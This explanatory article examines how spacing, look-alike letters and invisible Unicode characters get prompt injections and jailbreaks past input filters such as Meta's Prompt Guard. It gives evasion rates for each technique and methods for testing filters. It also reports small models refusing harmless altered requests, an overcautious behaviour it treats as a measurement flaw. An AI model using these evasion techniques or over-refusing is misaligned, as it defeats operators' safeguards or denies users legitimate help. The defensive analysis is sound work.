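# Spaces and simple character changes that get prompt injections past language-model filters

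## What an input filter checks and how text reaches a language model

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Many applications try to catch it with an input filter, which is any check that inspects text before it reaches the model and can block it. These filters often fail on text with trivial changes, such as a space between every letter or a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one that looks the same. The model can often still interpret the message. *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on filtering disguised prompts, attributes the success of such changes to this mismatch between what the model can interpret and what the defence can handle.

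### The path of one message

Suppose a travel company runs a chat assistant, and a customer types "Will the weather in Lisbon be good on Friday?" The company's server receives this as a string of characters and passes it to the input filter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for such filters, describe a common arrangement in which the filter receives one string and returns either a yes-or-no decision or a score, which a fixed cut-off turns into a decision. The filter blocks whatever it classes as an injection and forwards the rest unmodified. It keeps no record of earlier messages and never receives the model's answer. If it blocks a harmless question, no later step can correct the mistake, because the message never reaches the model.

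The word "unmodified" matters here. Whatever the filter does to its own copy of the text, the model gets the original characters.

Next the application inserts the customer's message into a prompt template, which is fixed text, including role labels, that surrounds every message. The template usually includes a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job in ordinary language. The application may also fetch and insert outside material, such as a web page with a forecast for Lisbon. If the operator filters only the customer's message, the web page goes unchecked.

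The tokenizer then splits the whole assembled prompt into the units a model processes, called tokens, and represents them as a sequence of numbers. The developer's instructions, the customer's question and the stranger's web page all arrive in that one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the root of the problem is that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt and only predict the next token. He doubts that anyone will fully fix this, which is one reason operators add filters and also a reason not to rely on them.

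### Prompt injection, jailbreak, and who sends the text

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. A customer is attempting a prompt injection when they try to get the travel assistant to ignore the company's instructions and recite its system prompt. They are attempting a jailbreak when they try to get dangerous advice that the model would normally refuse to give. A customer can attempt both in one message.

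Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, classes it as one. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called this classification a mistake when an earlier report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used it. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, treat the two as separate threats but acknowledge that the boundary can be ambiguous.

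This distinction matters to buyers. Hackett and colleagues left one of the detectors in their study, Protect AI's second version, out of their jailbreak tests because the company says it did not train that version to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak score would be a poor measure of how well that product does its intended job.

Injections also differ in who sends them. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types it into the application. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the application will later read. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve the candidate. NIST (2025) notes that an indirect injection often harms the application's own user, who has typed nothing suspicious. Vendors can use these terms differently. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, as Hackett and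 colleagues describe it, uses "direct" for jailbreaks and "indirect" for prompt injections.

### Three kinds of input filter

The simplest filter is a list of keywords and patterns. Shire and Kim wrote one as a baseline. It looks for phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoded text, and a single match marks the message as an injection. Such rules match an exact sequence of characters, so a pattern that searches for "weather" misses "w e a t h e r", where a space follows the w. The rule's author can allow for spaces, but David C is still wary of blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

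A detector is a trained classifier used as an input filter. Four of the six systems that Hackett and colleagues tested are small detectors fine-tuned from an encoder model, a language model that converts a text into numbers summarising it and does not write text. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples labelled as attack or harmless. Protect AI started from DeBERTa-v3-base (184 million parameters) for both versions of its detector, and the company Vijil started from ModernBERT. Meta built Prompt Guard, the detector that spaced text later defeated, on the multilingual mDeBERTa-v3-base, which Hackett and colleagues list at 86 million parameters.

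Such a detector can respond to wording that no rule lists. But it takes its input as tokens from its own tokenizer, up to a maximum length. Shire and Kim set the maximum at 256 tokens for a detector based on DistilBERT and 512 for one based on DeBERTa. An operator has to truncate longer text or check it in pieces.

Operators can also use a language model as the judge, either by prompting it for a verdict or by fine-tuning it for the task. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, which Shire and Kim include in their comparison, is a model of this type with about a billion parameters. A capable language model has the best chance of understanding altered text, but it costs the most to run on every message. NIST cautions that these judges can themselves be attacked and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. This is a serious weakness in a second line of defence, because an input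 that misleads the main model may also mislead the judge.

### Characters and tokens

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а is U+0430, but they look the same in most typefaces. Some code points display nothing, including the zero-width joiner (U+200D), which joins emoji together. AI Engineer, a site for software developers, gives the example of the emoji of a woman at a laptop, which appears as one character but consists of three code points and takes up 11 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for stored text.

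Before splitting text into tokens, a tokenizer may normalise it by rewriting different encodings of the same text into one standard form. Some tokenizers also convert capitals to lower case. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation for a popular tokenizer library, lists normalisation as optional, so two tokenizers that receive the same message can end up splitting different characters.

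Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates this with a toy corpus of the words hug, pug, pun, bun and hugs. The most common pair is u and g, which occurs 20 times, so BPE merges it first, into "ug". OpenAI's GPT-2 starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so it can encode any text, and adds 50,000 merges. Meta's Llama models also use BPE.

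DistilBERT and other relatives of the encoder BERT use WordPiece, which also merges pairs but ranks them by the pair's count divided by the product of its two parts' counts. In the same toy corpus, u and g score 20/(36 × 20), about 0.028, while g and s score 5/(20 × 5), or 0.05. WordPiece therefore merges g and s first, although they appear together only five times, because s never occurs there without a g before it.

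Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a large set of candidate pieces and repeatedly discarding those whose removal least harms its statistical fit to the training text. When a word can be split in several ways ("hugs" as hug + s, or as h + ug + s), it picks the most probable split. Google's T5 uses Unigram.

With any of these methods, common words tend to stay whole and unfamiliar strings break into fragments. In the middle of an English sentence, the GPT-2 tokenizer turns "weather" into a single token, `" weather"`, which includes the preceding space. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows the same pattern in shorter words, where " is" is token 318 and " the" is token 262. With a space between every letter, "weather" in the same position becomes seven tokens that look like one-letter words: `" w"`, `" e"`, `" a"`, `" t"`, `" h"`, `" e"`, `" r"`. The experiments in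 *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used "hello" in this form, as five letters each marked as the start of a new word.

Much smaller edits also split words into more tokens. The tokenizer in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) treats "development" as one token. Swapping two letters to make "develpoment" produces four (de, vel, p, oment), and dropping the p produces three. In a longer example from *Broken-Token*, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. If a detector's tokenizer gave similar counts, the plain passage would fit within Shire and Kim's 256-token limit and the enciphered one would not.

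The filter and the model also often use different tokenizers. If a DistilBERT detector screens messages for a Llama model, the detector splits each message into WordPiece tokens, while Llama splits the same message into BPE tokens.

### Kinds of character change

A character change alters the characters of a text but leaves its message recoverable. The table sorts the common changes by whether the characters used to make them are visible on screen.

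| Group | Change | What happens to "weather" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Spacing | `w e a t h e r` |
| Visible | Punctuation | `w.e.a.t.h.e.r` |
| Visible | Digits for letters | `w3ath3r` |
| Visible | Look-alike characters | `weаther`, with a Cyrillic а |
| Invisible | Zero-width characters | Looks normal, but a character such as U+200B sits between the letters |
| Invisible | Tag characters | Nothing shows; a set of undisplayed characters that mirrors the basic Latin alphabet spells the word |
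| Invisible | Variation selectors | Only an emoji shows; code points meant for choosing a character's display style carry the word |

Look-alike letters count as visible because they appear on screen, though a human reviewer would probably miss the swap. Hackett and colleagues tested twelve changes, including most of those above plus accented vowels, full-width letters, upside-down text and randomly deleted letters. Deletion is a borderline case because each missing letter makes the message harder to recover.

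Invisible characters are especially useful for indirect injection because a person who opens the web page or CV sees nothing odd, but the application still passes the hidden code points to the model.

### Counting a filter's errors

In a hypothetical test, someone runs a filter on 100 attacks, the same 100 attacks written as spaced text, and 1,000 harmless messages.

| Texts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
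|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, unaltered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The same attacks, spaced | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 2%. At that rate, a service that receives 50,000 harmless messages a day would turn away 1,000 of them.

The evasion rate is the share of altered attack texts that the filter passes as harmless, here 65%. Hackett and colleagues call this the attack success rate. Shire and Kim instead report recall on altered attacks, which is 100% minus the evasion rate.

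An evasion rate alone can mislead because it includes attacks that the filter would have missed anyway. A filter that passes 60 of 100 unaltered attacks would show an evasion rate of 60% even if adding spaces had no effect. Added evasion corrects for this by subtracting the filter's miss rate on the same texts unaltered. In the table, the spaces account for 55 percentage points of evasion (65 minus 10).

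These figures don't measure how the language model responds. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector classes it as harmless, and they caution that the model may still not carry out the attacker's instructions. An altered text has to get past the filter and still be clear enough for the model to act on.

A stray character in the prompt can also cause a failure that doesn't involve a filter, by changing the model's own answer. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports this for one space appended to the prompt template. The space changes the tokens at the end of the prompt, which changes the model's prediction of what comes next. Even a perfect input filter would not prevent this, because the application adds the template after the filter has finished. Recall and evasion rate cannot detect this failure, so a tester has to run the model with and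 without the extra space and compare the answers.

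## How spaces between letters defeated Meta's Prompt Guard

In July 2024 Robust Intelligence, a security company that is now part of Cisco, got 449 of 450 harmful prompts past a new detector from Meta by putting a space between every letter and deleting the punctuation. Meta had released the detector, Prompt-Guard-86M, on 23 July as part of Llama 3.1, a family of language models that anyone can download. Robust Intelligence reported the flaw to Meta the same week and published it on 29 July.

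### What Meta released

Meta built Prompt Guard by fine-tuning Microsoft's mDeBERTa-v3-base on harmless web text, ordinary user prompts, known attacks and its own synthetic injections, according to the model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). The "86M" counts only the parameters in the backbone, the layers that combine tokens into a representation of the whole text. Another 192 million parameters, more than two thirds of the total, form a lookup table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the backbone processes it.

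Prompt Guard labels text "jailbreak", "injection" or, if neither applies, "benign". "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override a model's system prompt or training. "Injection" is much broader and covers any command that seems out of place or addresses a language model. Meta's example is a line on a website with an instruction for the model to recommend one product over all others.

Meta advised operators to block user messages only if they were labeled as jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give a chat assistant instructions. For web pages and other third-party content, where instructions to a model are suspicious in themselves, it advised blocking text labeled as either a jailbreak or an injection.

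Meta published these results from its own tests:

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same sources as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from a new source, in English | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The same new jailbreaks, machine-translated | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections inside documents | 71.4% | 1.0% |

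Meta warned that the detector was "not immune to adaptive attacks", since attackers could download it and search for weaknesses. Meta still thought the detector was worth running because less motivated attackers tend to reuse well-known phrases that are easy to detect, and because an attack has to get past both the detector and the language model. Spaced text weakens the first argument, because even a less motivated attacker can add spaces to a well-known phrase in seconds.

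### The audit

In *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), Robust Intelligence compared each token's embedding in Prompt Guard with the same token's embedding in mDeBERTa, the model Meta fine-tuned to make Prompt Guard. Any difference should come from the fine-tuning.

They measured the difference as a mean absolute error, which is the average size of the changes, whether the numbers went up or down. If a token's embedding went from (0.20, −0.10, 0.05) to (0.21, −0.10, 0.03), the changes would be 0.01, 0 and 0.02, and the mean absolute error would be 0.01. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per token, but the calculation is the same.

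Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" had changed a lot. The change to "poem" makes sense because one known attack got ChatGPT to output its training data by asking it to repeat that word forever. Single English letters, emoji and Unicode symbols had hardly changed. The auditors suspected that the detector had learned little about isolated letters, so a prompt made up of them might pass.

The test used 450 prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a language model should refuse. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 in their original form, but only one after the letters were spaced out and the punctuation was removed. Recall fell from 100% to 0.2%, an evasion rate of 99.8%.

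Cisco, which republished the audit, notes that many attacks on classifiers must be carefully crafted for each input. In this attack, the same edit worked on almost every prompt.

### What the 99.8% figure covers

Most Sorry-Bench prompts are harmful requests that contain nothing meant to override anyone's instructions. Under the definitions on Meta's card, they aren't jailbreaks, and whether they count as injections depends on how broadly one reads that label.

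SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. These are probably the labels that Prompt Guard itself assigned. If so, an operator who blocked only the jailbreak label, as Meta advised for user messages, would have let 433 of the prompts through with no spaces added. Recall on the unaltered prompts would have been 3.8% (17/450), so spacing could have raised evasion by at most 3.8 points. The 99.8-point figure applies to an operator who blocks both labels, as Meta advised for third-party content. The 17 prompts labelled as jailbreaks also got through once spaced.

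The 100% starting point is hard to interpret too, because the auditors reported no results on harmless text. A detector that flagged every instruction would also have caught all 450 prompts. There are signs that Prompt Guard tended to flag harmless text. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a third-party library that runs the detector, notes that the detector's score for indirect injection covers harmless instructions as well as malicious ones. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that Prompt Guard flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore" as malicious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that other defences' high attack-rejection rates hid serious failures on harmless inputs.

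The missing control is a few hundred harmless instructions, such as "Write a packing list for Lisbon", run both plain and spaced. If Prompt Guard flagged most of the plain ones, its perfect score on Sorry-Bench would be little evidence that it can recognise attacks. If it flagged few, the audit would be much stronger evidence that spacing defeated a working detector.

Robust Intelligence added spaces and removed punctuation together, and did not report separate results for each change. The spaces probably mattered far more, because one of SC Media's examples contains no punctuation, and spacing alone changed its label from injection to benign.

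The 99.8% figure is the rate at which prompts got past the filter. The auditors relied on examples to show that language models could read spaced text. SC Media describes ChatGPT and Claude receiving a spaced request to ignore their instructions and reveal their system prompts, which both understood and refused. This shows that a model can read a prompt the detector misses, but not how often a model would comply. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard and lists no actual harm.

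### Did the letter embeddings cause the failure?

Robust Intelligence attributed the failure to the single-letter embeddings, which had barely changed in fine-tuning. But hardly any embeddings had changed much. The average change across all the tokens that the two models share was below 0.0003, and Prompt Guard still flagged every unaltered prompt. Small changes to tokens' embeddings evidently don't stop a detector from responding to those tokens.

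The comparison also leaves out the backbone. Fine-tuning can change how the backbone's layers combine tokens while barely changing the embeddings. If the backbone had learned to recognise a sequence of letters as a word from an attack, it could have done so with the original letter embeddings.

A simpler explanation is that Meta's training data contained little or no spaced text. This would also explain the unchanged embeddings, because training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when that token appears in the training text, and ordinary prompts rarely contain isolated letters other than "a" and "I". The auditors found a real weakness by examining the embeddings, but the audit shows only a correlation between small embedding changes and missed attacks.

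To tell the two explanations apart, someone could fine-tune mDeBERTa four times on otherwise identical data, then test each version on spaced attacks and spaced harmless texts that it had not seen in training. The last two columns give the result each explanation predicts.

| Spaced texts in training? | Single-letter embeddings | If the embeddings are the cause | If missing data is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
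| No | Free to change | Misses spaced attacks | Misses spaced attacks |
| Yes | Frozen at their original values | Misses them | Catches them |
| No | Made to change by training on isolated letters, such as multiple-choice answers | Catches them | Misses them |
| Yes | Free to change | Catches them | Catches them |

The run with frozen embeddings is the most informative, because if that detector catches spaced attacks, the letter embeddings didn't need to change. If even the last run fails, both explanations are doubtful, and the likely cause is the base model, which may be too small to assemble letters into words.

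The spaced training texts would have to include harmless ones. Otherwise the detector could learn to flag any text with spaces between the letters, and it would appear to succeed in the experiment without having learned to recognize the words in spaced text.

Another check needs no training. Prompt Guard is public, so anyone can replace all its embeddings with the originals from mDeBERTa and keep the fine-tuned backbone. If the hybrid still catches ordinary attacks, then most of what the detector learned from Meta's fine-tuning is in the backbone, and comparing embeddings is unlikely to explain its failures. Until someone runs these tests, missing data seems the better explanation because it accounts for the same evidence with fewer assumptions.

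### The first repair

When Robust Intelligence published its audit, Meta was still working on a fix. In its later version of the post, Cisco says that Meta had fixed the problem, but not how.

DragonHPC's library has an interim repair, which DragonHPC calls a hotfix for inserted spaces. Before the detector receives a text, a cleaning step removes "spaces that break apart larger tokens". This step changes only the copy that the detector classifies, not the detector itself.

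For a single word this works well. Deleting the spaces from `w e a t h e r` gives `weather`, and the tokenizer can produce the token that it would have produced for the normal spelling. Sentences are harder, because spaces also show where words begin and end. Suppose a customer's message contains this:

`t h e g u i d e i s n o w h e r e`

Without spaces, the text becomes `theguideisnowhere`, which could mean "the guide is now here" or "the guide is nowhere". If the sender left wider gaps between words, the cleaning step could use them to tell where each word ends, but many programs reduce repeated spaces to one before that step.

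Cleaning can also damage ordinary messages. A careless rule would join "to get her" into "together", turning "I want to get her a ticket" into "I want together a ticket". One odd word is unlikely to change the detector's result, but an operator who cleans every message should check the false-positive rate again, because the detector no longer sees exactly what people typed.

A cleaning step outside the detector protects only the applications that use it. DragonHPC turns this step on by default, but the basic usage example in Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* loads the detector directly and passes it uncleaned text. A developer who copied that example could mistake the original detector for a repaired one.

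### Prompt Guard 2

In April 2025, Meta announced a replacement for Prompt Guard in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million backbone parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement as one component of a security toolkit that Meta uses in its own products.

The change most relevant to spaced text is a modified tokenizer, which the new model card, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes as resistant to inserted whitespace and to words broken into fragments. Because the defence is now part of the detector's own tokenization, a developer is less likely to leave it out by accident. But neither the card nor the LlamaFirewall paper explains how it works or gives a detection rate for spaced text. Researchers have since got text altered in other ways past Prompt Guard 2.

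Meta also cut the three labels to two, "benign" and "malicious". A text now counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. Meta dropped the injection label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the first version produced too many false positives when it was used to detect task hijacking without information about what the user or application wanted. The same sentence can be a normal request from a customer and an attack on a web page, so a detector that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two.

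The narrower definition excludes some requests that operators may want to block. Suppose a hotel adds a polite line to its web page asking travel assistants to recommend it over all others, without asking them to ignore anything. This closely matches Meta's original example of an injection, but under the new definition the detector should let it through. An operator who wants to stop such requests needs another check. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend a separate component that uses a large language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's original goal.

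The new definition also means that repeating the 2024 audit would not test the repair. Most of the Sorry-Bench prompts don't try to override instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 should label them benign even without added spaces. A tester would need prompts that do try to override instructions, and would first have to confirm that the detector catches the unaltered versions.

Meta made a further change to the training objective, to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text. The detector gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the two logits into probabilities. Ordinary training with cross-entropy loss pushes the correct label's logit up and the other one down, and it keeps pushing a little even when the answer is already right. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy. For logits a and b, the standard definition is:

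E = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a harmless prompt scores 8 for benign and −8 for malicious, its energy is about −8. With scores of 2 and −2, its energy is about −2.02, and the detector still gives "benign" a probability of 98.2%. Meta penalises large negative energies on harmless prompts, which pushes the detector towards more moderate scores like 2 and −2. Meta does this to stop the detector from fitting the harmless training examples too closely, and reports that it makes the detector more precise on kinds of text it was not trained on.

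Meta compared the versions on a private benchmark, with each cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The first version caught 21.2% of attacks, the new 86-million-parameter version 97.5% and the 22-million-parameter version 88.7%. The first version's score looks surprisingly low given its area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987 on the same benchmark, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A few harmless texts with very high scores barely affect the AUC, but to keep false positives at 1%, the operator must then set the cut-off so high that most attacks fall below it. The low detection rate is another reason to doubt that the perfect score in the 2024 audit reflected a well-calibrated detector.

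Meta credits the new training objective for the improvement. Some of it may come from the narrower task, since the benchmark measures jailbreak detection and the new version no longer has to detect anything else. The model card reports an AUC of 0.998 for the new version. The LlamaFirewall paper reports 0.98, which is probably a misprint because it would be lower than the old version's AUC.

The paper also reports results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Without a filter, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model reduced that to 7.5%, and the share of tasks the agents completed dropped only slightly, from 47.7% to 47.0%. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that AgentDojo covers a narrow class of attacks. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of spacing, so the improvement doesn't show that the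 tokenizer repair worked.

Meta does not appear to have released a third version. Its documentation site lists Muse Glimmer, a model from August 2026, but Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still presents version 2 as the newest and tells developers to migrate to it. The original is still available, and the Hugging Face listing for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* shows about 4.5 million downloads. Anyone evaluating a product that uses "Prompt Guard" should therefore ask which version it runs and, if it is the first, whether anything removes inserted spaces before the text reaches the detector.

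## Testing a filter with altered text

To find out whether character changes defeat a filter, a tester needs both attacks and harmless texts, and needs the filter's verdict on each text before and after the changes. The test has five steps:

1. Choose attacks of the kind the vendor built the filter to catch, and harmless texts like those the application receives.
2. Fix the filter's cut-off, run the unaltered texts through it and record each verdict.
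3. Apply the same character changes to both groups.
4. Run the altered texts through the filter and compare each verdict with the one on the unaltered version.
5. Send the attacks to the language model, plain and altered, and count how often it acts on those that got past the filter.

The attacks can have a harmless goal, such as making the travel assistant end its answer with the word "pineapple". A program can then count successes by searching the answers for that word.

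### Choosing the texts

Web pages and emails, though easy to collect, can be poor substitutes for the text a filter will receive. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools such as a calendar or a bank's records return to AI agents. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00.

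These false alarms add up, because an agent usually reads several outputs to complete one task. By Liu's count, Protect AI's detector would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks.

Some of the harmless texts should also resemble attacks. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes trained in the usual way flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data lowered the rate to 3–16% in applications the probes had seen in training.

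Kale and Vishwanath also found that a classifier can pass the usual test for such probes without reading the text. A classifier that used only text lengths and position in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91–0.98. A tester can guard against this by checking whether length alone separates the attacks from the harmless texts. This check is more important with character changes because spacing nearly doubles a text's length. If a tester spaces out only the attacks, a filter can do well by flagging long texts.

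For indirect injections, the tester should put the altered text where an attacker could put it, such as a product name or a calendar entry, and let the application process it as usual. Software along the way may rewrite the text. Liu could not find injected text in AgentDojo's outputs by searching for the original wording, because the benchmark re-wraps long lines. Instead, he ran the same tool calls with and without the injection and labelled an output as injected if the two versions differed. A tester who uses character changes should also save the exact text that reaches the filter, because an application that strips invisible characters before filtering would make the filter look better than it is.

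### Why harmless texts need the same changes

Suppose a filter flags every text that has spaces between its letters. It catches all the spaced attacks, so its evasion rate is zero, but it also blocks harmless questions such as `w i l l i t r a i n`. A tester who altered only the attacks would miss these false positives and rank the filter best.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models. They counted how often four small open models refused 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, written first in plain text and then in look-alike characters.

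| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama has the best score on altered harmful requests alone and Qwen is tied for the lowest, but the ranking reverses in the last column, where harmless requests also count. Zhang and colleagues calculate a harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. With altered text, Llama's gap fell from 82 points to zero, meaning it refused both kinds of request equally often, while Qwen's fell from 81 to 61.

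For a filter, the same subtraction is recall minus the false-positive rate, both measured on altered text. A filter that catches 95% of attacks with added spaces but also flags 90% of harmless texts with added spaces has a gap of only 5 percentage points.

Filters can also flag harmless requests more often when the text is altered. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by the developers of a filter built on a small language model, reports that the filter flagged 500 of 3,599 altered harmless requests (13.9%) in a Russian test set, but only 69 of 4,234 plain ones (1.6%). Testing only the plain requests would have underestimated the false-alarm rate on altered text by a factor of more than eight.

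Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a filter should block text simply because it has been altered. This may be a sensible policy for text with a space between every letter, since few honest users write that way, but an operator can enforce it with a simple rule, without a detector. It is a much worse policy for some other changes. A filter that treats accented vowels as suspicious will block customers who write in Portuguese, and one that reacts to zero-width joiners will block some ordinary emoji. The tester should therefore report the false-positive rate for each change separately, so that the operator can compare it with what real customers type.

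Some attacks also wrap the altered text in a message telling the model that the text is encoded. Zhang and colleagues used such a wrapper and checked its effect by putting it around unaltered requests. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests with the wrapper and 10% without it, so most of its over-refusal came from the wrapper rather than the look-alike characters. For Qwen, the wrapper made almost no difference (12% against 11%). Without this control, a tester would attribute the wrapper's effect to the characters.

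### The Mindgard and Lancaster study

Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six filters against twelve character changes in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, a joint study by the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University. The final version appeared in August 2025. They applied the changes to 476 prompt injections from a public dataset and 78 jailbreaks from an open-source collection. The table shows each filter's evasion rate, averaged over the twelve changes.

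| Filter | Injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 91.67% |
| Protect AI v1 | 77.32% | 51.39% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 73.08% |
| Protect AI v2 | 20.26% | Not tested |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | Not reported | 72.54% |

The most effective changes hid the message in characters that display nothing. Text carried by an emoji's variation selectors got past every filter every time, and tag characters got 90.15% of injections through. Digits in place of letters (81.18%) and characters that reverse the direction of text (78.69%) were the next most effective. Accents, look-alikes, zero-width characters, underlines and full-width letters had average rates between 44% and 76%. Deletion characters (control codes such as backspace) were the least effective, at 26.82% for injections and 7.95% for jailbreaks.

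Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, a summary of the study, attributes the 100% result to the filters' tokenizers, which removed the hidden text and left only an emoji to classify. A filter with this flaw would pass any message hidden in the same way, and a better cut-off would not help.

An average over twelve changes depends on which twelve the testers picked. Protect AI v2's average of 20.26% includes 100% for hidden emoji text, and without that change the average is 13.0%. An attacker has no reason to choose a change at random, so the filter's worst result on altered text that the model can still read is more useful than its average.

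Hackett and colleagues altered only attacks. They kept the 650 attacks in their injection dataset's test set and left out the other 1,410 texts, which could have served as harmless controls. The study therefore can't show whether the filters with low evasion rates recognised altered attacks or flagged altered text in general.

### How much evasion did the changes add?

Azure Prompt Shield missed 71.98% of the altered injections, but it had already missed 41.08% before anyone altered them, so the character changes added about 31 percentage points. The same subtraction gives about 70 points for Meta's Prompt Guard, which missed almost none of the unaltered attacks, and about 4 for Protect AI v2.

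Azure and Meta have nearly the same evasion rate, but the changes weakened Meta's Prompt Guard more than twice as much. Azure's larger problem was that it missed many injections even when the text was unaltered. Cleaning up altered text before classification might help Prompt Guard a lot, but Azure would still miss about 41% of injections.

The subtraction is valid only if both rates come from the same texts, and they may not. Hackett and colleagues started with 650 attacks and removed the jailbreaks, which left 476 injections. But the reported miss rate of 41.08% on unaltered text doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 476, since 195 misses give 40.97% and 196 give 41.18%. On the full 650 attacks, 267 misses give 41.08% after rounding. The unaltered baseline therefore seems to include the 174 jailbreaks that Hackett and colleagues say they removed.

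If the altered results also cover all 650, the subtraction still gives the added evasion, but for injections and jailbreaks combined. If they cover only the 476 injections, as the study describes, Azure's added evasion is much less certain. Azure could have missed as few as 93 of the unaltered injections (if it missed all 174 jailbreaks) or as many as 267 (if it missed no jailbreaks), which puts the added evasion between 16 and 52 percentage points. Meta's figure barely changes, because its detector missed almost none of the 650 and so can't have missed many of the 476.

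The estimate of 4 points of added evasion for Protect AI v2 may be too low. That version isn't meant to catch jailbreaks, so any jailbreaks in the baseline probably account for more than their share of the misses. Its miss rate on injections alone would then be lower than the roughly 16% implied by the subtraction, and the added evasion would be more than 4 points.

In the Protect AI figures, the eleven changes other than hidden emoji text had an average evasion rate of 13.0%, below the baseline of roughly 16%. Taken at face value, most of the changes made the detector catch more attacks. The mismatched samples could explain this, or the detector could be flagging text because it looks strange. The second explanation is plausible because Liu found that the same detector flags many harmless tool outputs. Testing the detector on altered harmless texts would help show which explanation is right.

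Anyone can repeat the baseline for the downloadable filters. Mindgard's released samples pair each altered text with its original, so a tester can run a filter on both and measure the difference in results. The baseline is harder to repeat for Azure's filter, because Microsoft hosts it and may have changed it since the study.

### Checking whether the model still acts on the text

The abstract of *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* describes evasion "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the altered prompts still work as attacks. In the limitations section, however, Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may weaken the prompts. They did some checks, but say that measuring the loss would take a more rigorous analysis. Their evasion rates are therefore good evidence about the filters but much weaker evidence about the danger to an application.

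None of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested could read text written in tag characters, the change that got about 90% of injections past the filters in the Mindgard study. All four were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be able to read it. Still, an operator protecting a small model could put a lot of effort into defending against a change that poses little danger to it.

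Readability also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues wrote requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, three of the models read them perfectly. Mistral could not read them at all and refused every request, harmless or harmful. A test that counted only refusals would have given it a perfect safety score. Testers can easily check for this problem by giving the model harmless altered texts and asking it to repeat them in normal spelling.

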